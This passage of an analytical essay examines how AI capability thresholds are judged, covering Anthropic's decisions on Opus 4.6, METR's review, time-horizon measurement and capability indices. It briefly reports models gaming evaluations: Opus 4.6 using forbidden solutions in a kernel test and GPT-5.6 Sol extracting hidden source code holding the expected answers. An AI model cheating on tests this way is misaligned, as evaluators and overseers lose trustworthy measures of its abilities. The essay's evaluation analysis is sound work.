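| Writing a compiler, basic tests | 90% | 98.2% | Not given |
| Writing a compiler, complex tests | 90% | 65.83% | 40 hours |
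| Scaled-down research projects (weighted average) | 0.6 | 0.6124 | Not given |

Opus 4.6 missed three of these marks, including the one for the lowest level. If the rule had required a model to meet every mark, it would have stayed below the threshold. Anthropic instead concluded that the model had "roughly reached" the marks and that the tests could no longer rule out AI R&D-4. Its summary of the research tasks mentions the forecasting failure but not the compiler failure.

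This was probably the right way to read the results, even though Anthropic had no written rule for combining them. The model missed the bug-fixing mark by little more than one problem, and the problems were selected from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which OpenAI later found many faulty problems. The compiler failure is more informative because the complex tests represent about a week of human work, but an entry-level researcher might fail that task too.

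One of the passes, on the scaled-down research projects, was just as narrow. Anthropic weights each task by its quality and by how well it covers important research skills. Opus 4.6 beat the threshold by 0.0124, and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had already beaten it by 0.004. Slightly different weights could have put either model below the threshold.

Anthropic ran every test 30 times and usually reported the best result. As with OpenAI's Cyber Range, the best result helps to rule out an ability but is weak evidence that the model succeeds consistently. On the medium forecasting task, for example, Opus 4.6 reached the mark in only one trial.

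Anthropic calls most of these tests saturated because the model has passed the mark on them, so they no longer give a reason to keep it out of the category. The tests can still show differences between models, such as between one that makes training code run 34 times faster and one that makes it run 50 times faster.

### The kernel task

A kernel is a small piece of code that does some of an AI model's heavy arithmetic. Anthropic estimates that making the test code 4 times faster takes a human expert about an hour, 200 times faster about 8 hours, and 300 times faster about 40 hours. The formal mark was 100 times faster, but Anthropic also compared the result with the 300-times level because it represents a full week of expert work.

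With Anthropic's standard harness, which it calls a scaffold, Opus 4.6 reached 190×, a little less than a day's work. With an experimental harness, the same model reached 427×, well beyond the 40-hour level. Anthropic concluded that its existing tools were holding back some of the model's ability.

That makes it harder to rule the threshold out, because a better harness could appear soon after release. However, Opus 4.6 used solutions that the instructions forbade in two parts of a kernel test, and Anthropic doesn't say whether this affected the 427× result. The result also isn't evidence that the model can manage a week of ordinary research, since a kernel task has a clear goal and gives quick feedback on every attempt.

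### Sixteen employees

Anthropic then based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff. The company asked them whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, with improvements to its harness and tools. They were to answer yes if they thought the probability was above 50%.

Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Some of those last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with their view, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 out of 16.

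The employees also estimated how much the model increased their productivity. The median estimate was 100%, or double the output, and the range was 30% to 700%. Some said that, with guidance, the model could finish a week's entry-level work in less than a day. But they also said it struggled to change plans given new information, keep track of large codebases, and understand the company's priorities.

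Anthropic had not set a pass mark for the survey. It expected a model at the threshold to receive many yes answers, across most or all areas of the company's work. That standard seems too demanding for ruling out a danger. If a quarter of the staff thought that a model could replace a junior colleague, there would be a substantial chance that it could, even if most disagreed. In the survey, five of the 16 first answers (31%) were that the model could.

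The choice of employees also matters. Earlier surveys focused on heavy users of Claude, but this one deliberately included other staff because Anthropic thought heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate. But people who have used a model less may not know what it can do.

Anthropic also looked at how employees used Claude for coding, and found a significant number of real tasks that the model failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. This evidence deserves more weight than the survey, because the threshold requires *full* automation and these failures are direct evidence that the model hasn't met it. Anthropic didn't publish how many such failures it found.

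The company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic admitted that the case was weaker than for any earlier model and that near-future models would probably be able to cross it. It also published a Sabotage Risk Report, which was intended to meet the standard for the written case that AI R&D-4 requires. OpenAI put GPT-5.3-Codex in the higher category as a precaution. Anthropic instead left Opus 4.6 in the lower category but met the main requirements of the higher one, which made a mistake about the category less serious.

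### METR's review

Anthropic used the same survey as its main evidence when it argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, agrees with the conclusion but finds Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it.

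The most serious problem with the survey was that its lowest answer covered every probability below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, the result would still have been 0 out of 16, even though 40% is far too high to rule out the possibility. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

The survey may also have encouraged low answers. Its title mentioned ASL-4, the next safety level, and employees read at the start that their answers would be a main input in ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk. METR saw summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had applied strong pressure, but people may still give more reassuring answers in a conversation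 than on a form.

METR also doubted that employees could judge such things accurately, because its experiments on how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it skeptical of people's own estimates. A larger sample wouldn't fix that, though 16 is small. If one in ten of Anthropic's technical staff believed that the model could replace a junior researcher, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 19% of the time.

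Even the count of 0 out of 16 was wrong, because one of the five employees Anthropic contacted never directly answered the question. METR (2026) included this among the significant issues in its original review. After the follow-ups, the other 15 employees thought the probability was below 50%.

Anthropic told METR that this employee "was clearly answering something different". METR expected the company to correct the count and to say that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the harness, a qualifier the Risk Report left out. METR therefore left both complaints out of its updated review. The corrections address how Anthropic described the survey, but not the survey's 50% option or leading questions.

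METR reached its own conclusion mostly from other evidence. Its tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research on its own in the key fields, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating any of those fields. Anthropic didn't have the evidence from public use when it decided whether to release the model.

METR's other main objection was that a model doesn't have to replace researchers completely to speed up AI progress. This objection would apply even if the survey had been perfect. If a model wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analyzed the results while people chose what to study, progress could still be much faster. So although METR agreed that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research, it was uncertain whether this was enough to call the risk low.

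### From thresholds to risk reports

The Risk Report that METR reviewed falls under version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic introduced in February 2026. Under the earlier version, the main question about a new model was whether it had crossed a capability threshold, because that triggered fixed safeguards. Version 3 still has capability thresholds, but each is one part of a longer argument about how much risk the company's models pose overall.

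Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes an argument of this kind. Its chapter on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its makers didn't intend, makes eight main claims. Three of them are that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that the expected harm from known problems is low, and that safeguards would probably limit several kinds of harm. Good safeguards can therefore make up for greater capability in the final judgement, as a high score can make up for a low one in an average.

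The overall risk can also change for reasons unrelated to a benchmark. In July, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of a new model, Claude Opus 5, as "very low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, raised the rating to "low". The reason was greater uncertainty after the company disclosed incidents involving its models' behavior in cybersecurity tests, which is information a capability threshold would not have taken into account.

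The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check whether a risk is "low" or "very low" as easily as they can check that 21.24 is less than 22.5. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complains that the August report several times concedes an objection and then leaves its conclusion unchanged. He also notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee Anthropic, could have requested an external review but didn't.

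Anthropic also updated the research threshold. For Opus 5, it considered whether the model was close to substituting for Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, and whether AI had dramatically accelerated the company's progress. It concluded that neither was true. The second question covers the possibility METR had raised, that progress could speed up a great deal before a model can replace anyone.

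### Why 80%, 26% and 52× don't add up to a doubling

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, found no sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI, and judged the model to be "far from substituting" for Anthropic's researchers and engineers. It reached these conclusions even though, judging by several of Anthropic's own figures, Claude appeared to be doing much of the company's research by then.

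The first figure is the share of lines of code merged into Anthropic's main codebase that the company could trace to Claude. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reported that this share was more than 80% in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure probably understates Claude's share slightly, because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools. Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026) gave a company figure of 90% in November, but Anthropic's leaders had already used that number for a broader count that included scripts and experimental code.

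Neither number measures how fast research is going. If an engineer decides what to build, explains it to Claude and checks the result, Claude may write every line while the engineer still does much of the work. A typical engineer also merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

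The 52× figure comes from a task in which Claude speeds up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3× speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×. This appears to be the same task on which Opus 4.6 scored 34×, so a test that could no longer rule anything out was still useful for comparing models.

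The speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was. Anthropic warns that it does not get a 52× speed-up when it trains its real models. Experts have presumably worked on that training code for years, so there is less left to improve.

The third figure, 26%, comes closest to the threshold. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic rated its research and engineering tasks on a scale from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. In August, Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means Claude does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. None of the work was fully autonomous, but more than 90% was at or above the level just below leading, where Claude does large parts of a task under close direction.

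Replacing an entry-level researcher would require more than this, because someone still has to choose and supervise the tasks. Anthropic's employees say that choosing what to work on is the main thing people still do better. Mythos Preview suggested a better next step than the researcher's in 64% of cases where Anthropic knew the researcher had taken a wrong turn. The models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time when the researcher had made a strong choice.

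There is also a mathematical reason why a large gain on some tasks can have a small effect overall. Suppose AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times faster and the rest stays the same. Then the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*)

This is Amdahl's law, from computing. If writing code takes 30% of the time (an invented figure) and becomes 50 times faster, the whole process becomes only 1.42 times faster. To double the overall pace, AI would have to save at least half of the total time.

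The share of work that Claude leads, 26%, can't determine whether the acceleration threshold has been crossed. If that figure is a share of working time, and this work now takes no time at all, the pace would rise by a factor of 1.35 with no other changes. If Claude's help also made the other 74% of the work go 1.5 times as fast, the pace would slightly more than double.

Anthropic has run into the limits that Amdahl's law describes. People now struggle to review code as quickly as Claude writes it, and employees have more ideas than the company can pursue. Claude also does some work that nobody would otherwise have done. The median respondent in a March poll of 130 research employees said Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the real gain was somewhat smaller, and even a fourfold gain in individual output wouldn't mean that new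 models arrive four times as fast.

### What counts as a doubling

The finding about Opus 5.5 depends on the words "sustained" and "AI-attributable". In April, Anthropic measured how much faster its models' scores on a broad capability index were rising. They were rising 1.86 times as fast as before if the new trend began with Opus 4.5, or 4.28 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6. The second estimate covers only about two months, so one unusually good model can account for most of it. Requiring a sustained increase guards against that, but it also means Anthropic will recognize a real acceleration only after it has lasted for some time.

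Deciding how much of an increase is due to AI is even harder. On November 5, METR published an analysis of Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the analysis's main finding was that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the Opus 5.5 card. A company can also move faster because it has more computing power, more staff or better ideas from people. If AI made development 1.4 times faster and everything else together made it 1.43 times faster, development would be twice as fast overall, but only the 1.4 would count toward Anthropic's threshold. These numbers are invented, and in practice nobody can separate the two effects so neatly, because researchers who use Claude may also have better ideas or make better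 use of their computers.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. METR also concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, and that the pace could increase further by default.

Anthropic removed a lot from the published version, including what exactly was driving the speed-up. McCandlish said that the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. But outsiders would need those details to judge how much of the doubling came from AI. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where the company stood against the Responsible Scaling Policy.

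## METR's time horizon: one difficulty scale, several readings

METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's risk report, measures AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete take a skilled person. A system's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR proposed this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A company that set its thresholds in hours on this scale would have only one indicator, but it could still place the same model in different categories, depending on several choices in how the horizon is calculated.

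### From task times to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of a task. METR pays professionals with about five years of experience on average to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. METR estimates the length of some tasks because it has no reliable times for them.

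The model then tries each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, using the logarithm of the task's length, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The curve can be written as

*p*(*t*) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

where *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon.

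The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works on them. The AI usually finishes several times faster. Its chance of success is about even across tasks at the horizon length, but varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

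### What a scale in hours offers

Points on different benchmarks have no common unit, but hours seem to mean the same thing on every task. Hours also cover a very wide range of ability. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the original tasks between one second and 16 hours, so the same scale could compare models from 2019 and 2025. Most people also have some idea of what a day's work is.

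The same multiple of human time can be a small or a large step in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. The AIs found tasks that take humans 2 minutes almost as hard as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

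An hour on one benchmark may also differ from an hour on another because the human times come from different people. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates how long a median AI researcher would take without AI help. METR timed experienced contractors and let them use language models on some tasks. If AI help makes people faster, the same task will be shorter on METR's scale, and the same model will have a shorter horizon.

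### The choice of success rate

Suppose a company has three categories, with thresholds made up for this example. Category 1 covers horizons under 8 hours, category 2 covers 8 to 40 hours, and category 3 covers anything longer.

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%. Both horizons put it in category 1, although a threshold at one hour would have separated them. The choice of success rate also affects how large the progress between models looks. *tdko's Shortform* (Tdo, 2025) lists GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. Opus 4.5's horizon was therefore more than twice as long as GPT-5's at 50%, but only two minutes longer at 80%.

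Using a lower success rate can change the category. A logistic curve through the two Opus 4.5 results has a *b* of about 0.58 and falls to 10% success at about 206 hours, well into category 3. That figure is unreliable because it is far beyond the longest task in the set. But someone who cares about a one-in-ten chance of success needs to know about tasks much longer than 5 hours, which the 50% horizon doesn't cover.

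The appropriate success rate depends on the consequences of failure. An attacker who can try again may accept 10%, while a company that wants to leave a model unsupervised may need 99%. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

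| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Category of the estimate | Categories in the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | 3 | 2 and 3 |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | 3 | Not known |

METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model cheated, which can underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Discarding these attempts avoids that problem, but it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. Counting them as successes seems wrong for a category about software engineering, though a category about hacking might reasonably include the ability to break into a test environment.

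METR did not consider any of the three time-horizon figures robust, so it used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly ahead of its competitors.

### When the answer is "undecided"

If a confidence interval contains a threshold, the results are compatible with the categories on both sides of it. An accurate report would then give the result as "undecided between categories 1 and 2", even if the central estimate falls in category 2. For the 11.3-hour estimate, there is roughly a one in five chance that the true horizon is below 8 hours, assuming the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

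METR calculates the interval by repeatedly resampling the tasks and the model's attempts, so it reflects uncertainty from chance but not uncertainty about whether cheating should count as failure. A company should therefore name a single category only if the whole interval lies inside it and the other defensible ways of scoring lead to the same category, and GPT-5.6 Sol meets neither condition.

A company can choose safeguards even while a model's category is "undecided". If the two possible categories require the same safeguards, the choice between them doesn't matter yet. Otherwise, the company can use precautionary classification.

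But a scale that nearly always returns "undecided" isn't much use. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which covers all three invented categories. The upper end is more than 12 times the lower end, so no interval that wide could fit inside category 2, which spans only a factor of 5. Either the categories have to be wider than the measurement error, or the measurement has to be more precise.

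### Too few long tasks

The intervals are so wide partly because METR has few tasks that are hard enough for the best models. METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, of which 31 took people 8 hours or more. It had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the others.

More long tasks reduce the uncertainty. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate with the old collection, which had 14 long tasks, and 2.3 times with the new one, which has 31. METR still calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable, so a company could not sensibly apply a 40-hour threshold with the new collection.

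Errors in the human times add to the problem. In a March note, METR (2026) guessed that correcting for this noise might reduce the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. A 30% cut would lower Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 8.4, and a 60% cut would lower it to 4.8, which is in category 1. The same noise probably makes 80% horizons too short.

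*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested other possible errors. METR averages only successful human attempts, which can make a task look shorter than it is if many people gave up. Accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

The rate of progress was much more stable, with the doubling time changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. That is reassuring for forecasters, because an error that makes every horizon twice as long doesn't change the doubling time. That stability doesn't help with classification, which depends on the horizon itself.

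### Two scores on the same day

GPT-6 Astra's scores on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day, are another case of one indicator with two values. METR's values for GPT-5.6 Sol came from scoring the same attempts in different ways, while ARC Prize's came from separate attempts with different harnesses. Both of ARC Prize's scores are valid, and testing on more games would make each more precise but would not close the gap between them. Anyone who sets a threshold therefore has to specify the harness along with the score.

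The harness also affects time horizons, though apparently much less. When METR reran the old tasks on new testing software, its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while its estimate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes. Both changes were well within the confidence intervals.

### Work that is harder to score

METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and software can check the results. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and it expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A company that wants a category for "a day's work" would have to specify which kind of work it means.

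OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. In October, they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The 50% horizon on this work would probably be less than four hours, which falls in the invented category 1. Success rates also varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models.

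Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such figures that METR's chart and forecasts based on it greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He thinks benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks because those are easier to mark. This is a good reason not to read a software horizon as a general one, but it isn't evidence that METR measured its own tasks badly. Also, company staff already know a project's background, so a job that takes them four hours might take METR's contractors much longer.

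METR has started to test a wider range of work. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 with five separate tasks, including a contest to speed up the training of a small language model and a test of conceptual reasoning. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, gives METR's results for public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

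A model can now have a long time horizon on software tasks and a poor result on judgement. A company that classifies research ability would again need a rule for combining the two results.

### Irregular's success curve

Irregular, the company that tested OpenAI's models for hacking ability, uses a similar curve without converting difficulty into hours. In its *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, evaluators sort tests into difficulty levels, run each test several times and calculate the success rate at each level. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which its success rate falls to a preset value, such as 10%.

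Suppose a model succeeds 95%, 70%, 40%, 12% and 3% of the time at difficulty levels 1 to 5 (invented figures). With straight lines between the points, its success rate falls to 50% at about level 2.7 and to 10% at about level 4.2. The model would therefore reach a threshold set at level 4 if the threshold required 10% success, but not if it required 50%.

Irregular admits that reducing the curve to one number loses information. Two models could both cross 10% at level 4.2 even if one is nearly perfect up to level 3 and the other is unreliable from the start.

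The company measures each skill separately instead of merging them into that number, then compares the levels with the requirements of a particular threat. One threat may have several routes, each with its own set of minimum levels, and the model poses the risk if it meets any complete set. This combines two of the basic rules, all-must-pass within each route and any-one between routes. A model that is excellent at writing deceptive emails would not qualify as an autonomous attacker on large company networks, because that skill alone isn't enough for any route.

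The hard part is listing the routes. If the evaluators overlook one, a dangerous model can fail every set they wrote down.

### ADeLe: a level on each of 18 dimensions

ADeLe, a method that Zhou and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026, has 18 scales, including attention, logical reasoning and several kinds of knowledge. A written guide defines the levels of each scale, and a language model uses the guides to rate how much of each ability a question demands. The researchers then plot a model's success against the demand on each scale. The model's level on a scale is roughly the demand at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher.

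One ADeLe dimension, Volume, represents how long a task would take a person, so it closely resembles METR's scale. The ADeLe Team calls time very predictive but argues that the other 17 dimensions improve predictions substantially.

They tested this by predicting which questions 15 models would answer correctly. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that the method gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. Scores ranged across models from 0.775 to 0.882 for new questions from familiar tasks, and were only slightly lower, from 0.732 to 0.851, for tasks the method had not seen.

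Any scale meant to measure general ability should be tested this way. If a category is meant to show what a system can do, it should predict results on tasks that weren't used to set it. But AUROC measures only whether the questions are in the right order. A method could rank them well and still give probabilities that are consistently too high, which would matter for a threshold at 50%.

The models in the test were also fairly old, with GPT-4o and o1 among the strongest. The team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since it developed the first version in early 2025. That version has no questions rated above level 5, so any score above 5 is extrapolated. It also covers only text, with no outside tools, and its results reveal little about performance on the long computer tasks that METR uses.

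Another objection is that an ADeLe profile can understate a model's strength in one area because of a weakness in another, a problem that separate scales are meant to prevent. Suppose a question demands level 4 in mathematics and level 3 in chemistry, and a model that is brilliant at mathematics fails it because it knows no chemistry. ADeLe counts this as a failure at level 4 in mathematics, since that is the question's highest demand.

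Even an accurate profile doesn't determine a category. A rule that admits a system for reaching any one of 18 levels would probably admit many by mistake. A company would do better to choose the few dimensions that a particular threat requires and set a minimum level for each, as Irregular does with its routes.

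## Capability indices: many benchmarks reduced to one number

ADeLe describes a model with 18 numbers, but many capability indices use only one. A company could start a category at a certain value of such an index without having to resolve conflicts between benchmark scores itself, because the method of calculating the index determines how much each score counts.

Two well-known indices combine benchmark scores into one number, but they set the weights differently. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimates each benchmark's weight from the data. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, chooses the weights itself.

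### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

To make scores comparable, Epoch AI first rescales each benchmark so that random guessing scores zero, according to its *Included benchmarks*. Guessing on a four-option test gives 25%, so a raw score of 70% becomes (70 − 25) ÷ (100 − 25) = 60%. Epoch also adjusts the maximum score for known errors. About 40% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath Tier 4 were faulty, so the highest possible score is 60% and a raw 30% counts as 50%.

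If a model has several scores on one benchmark, for example at different levels of reasoning effort, Epoch keeps the highest to capture the upper end of what the model can do.

The index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, and most models have taken only some of the tests. To fill the gaps, Epoch assumes that each model has a single capability and each benchmark a single difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, relate them to the score by

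score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*x*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's slope. The expected score is 50% when capability equals difficulty, approaches 100% when capability is far higher, and approaches zero when capability is far lower. The slope sets how quickly the score rises with capability. If all the tasks are about equally hard, a small gain in capability lets a model solve many of them at once, so the slope is steep.

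A computer estimates all of these values together, adjusting them until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. The index can therefore compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models have scores on benchmarks from both sets.

The formula doesn't fix the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, which also gives every other model a range of plausible values.

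### The same scores in two orders

Epoch estimates that WeirdML (unusual machine learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes, 0.08 and 0.21. A model therefore needs about 35 more index points to raise its score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

Suppose two models have taken both tests. The last row of the table gives the capability that best fits each model's two scores, with Epoch's difficulties and slopes held fixed. The fit uses least squares, the method Ho and colleagues used.

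| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| WeirdML score (invented) | 70% | 50% |
| ARC-AGI score (invented) | 55% | 70% |
| Plain average | 62.5% | 60% |
| Fitted capability | 147.6 | 148.8 |

A ranks first by the average, but B ranks first by the fit. A's lead on WeirdML is larger than B's lead on ARC-AGI, but the fit gives WeirdML less weight because WeirdML's curve has a shallow slope. Near the middle of each curve, an error of five percentage points changes the implied capability by about 2.5 index points on WeirdML and about 1 on ARC-AGI.

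This is good statistics if both tests measure the same ability. If they don't, A may be better at machine learning, and the fit treats much of that strength as noise. A company that wants to classify research ability would then have good reason to use the average or WeirdML alone.

### Weights chosen by hand

Artificial Analysis averages benchmark scores. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives equal weight to four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. The nine evaluations in these categories each carry between 5% and 15% of the total weight. One scored definition of artificial general intelligence also weights its categories equally.

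Only three of the nine evaluations are versions of benchmarks on Epoch's list. The two indices can therefore rank models differently because they use different tests, as well as because they combine scores differently.

Some of the weighting in an index is hard to see because it comes from how scores are scaled. AA-Briefcase, a set of simulated office projects, has an official weight of 15% in Artificial Analysis's index. It rates models with Elo points, as in chess, and Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000 to get a score between 0 and 1. An extra 100 Elo points therefore adds 0.75 points to the index. If the firm divided by 1,000 instead, the same improvement would add 1.5 points, with no change in the official weight.

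The index also rewards good conduct. In AutomationBench-AA, where models carry out office tasks across several business apps, a model scores zero on a task if it breaks one of the rules, even if it finishes the job. That makes sense for a business choosing software, but a safety category is about what a model can do, including what it can do by breaking rules.

An average can also hide a very uneven profile. Raschka gives the category scores behind the total of 26.0 for Mistral Large 4:

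| Knowledge work | Coding | Science | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40.6 | 18.9 | 13.0 | 31.7 |

With an invented threshold of 30, the model would pass on knowledge work and general ability, fail on coding and science, and fail overall.

### The evidence for a single general ability

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't capture everything a model can do. They used one because it was the simplest version of the method, then checked how well it reproduced the actual benchmark scores. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the single number explained 81% of the variation between models on average. Some of the remaining errors were systematic. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

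*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports a stricter test, using a July 2026 copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. The copy had complete results on 12 benchmarks for 96 model configurations, each being one model at one effort setting. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79.

Zhu then found the weighted sum of the 12 scores that captures the most variation between models. This sum, the first principal component, captured 79.4% of the variation, as much as 9.53 separate benchmarks would. The second component captured only as much as 0.91 benchmarks would. In random data of the same size, the second component can easily reach 1.57, so only the first counts as a factor under the usual rule.

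Zhu also tested whether one number was enough for prediction. Four of the twelve benchmarks represent paid professional or agentic work. Zhu hid each of these four in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their mean or three separate factors. The mean explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and the three factors explained 81%. With each benchmark scaled to a variance of 1, using the three factors instead of the mean reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), or about a sixth.

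Both findings can be true because the rule for counting factors includes a second pattern only if it is large enough to stand out from chance among 96 configurations, while the prediction test measures whether a second pattern improves predictions at all. Suppose two models have the same average, but one is slightly better at every task that involves using tools. This difference is tiny compared with the gap between a weak model and a strong one, but it still helps predict their scores on another tool-using test.

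The prediction result held for linear methods but reversed for methods based on decision trees, although these predicted the hidden scores less well. No standard rule would have chosen three factors, but Zhu also tried two, four and five, and all of them beat the single index.

Earlier studies also disagree about the number of factors. Zhu reports that Burnell and colleagues found three factors across 29 language models and 27 tasks, while Maimon and colleagues found eight across 60 models and 44 benchmarks. The count depends partly on the rule for deciding when a factor is large enough to keep, so a company can't look up how many abilities its scale should have.

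For classification, the size of the remaining error matters more. When Zhu predicted a hidden benchmark from the mean, the typical error was 0.47 standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, a model predicted to score that far below a threshold still has about a one in six chance of reaching it. A single number therefore separates weak models from strong ones fairly well, but is much less reliable near a threshold.

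### The effect of release date

Benchmarks agree partly because newer models score better on nearly everything. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among children aged 4 to 14 because both increase with age, but shoe size barely predicts vocabulary among ten-year-olds.

In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half the variation in the leading factor. After Zhu subtracted from each score the part that the model's release date would predict, the leading factor's share of the variation the benchmarks share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%.

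The 95% interval for this fall runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7, so there may have been no fall. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the estimated fall grew to 24.1 points.

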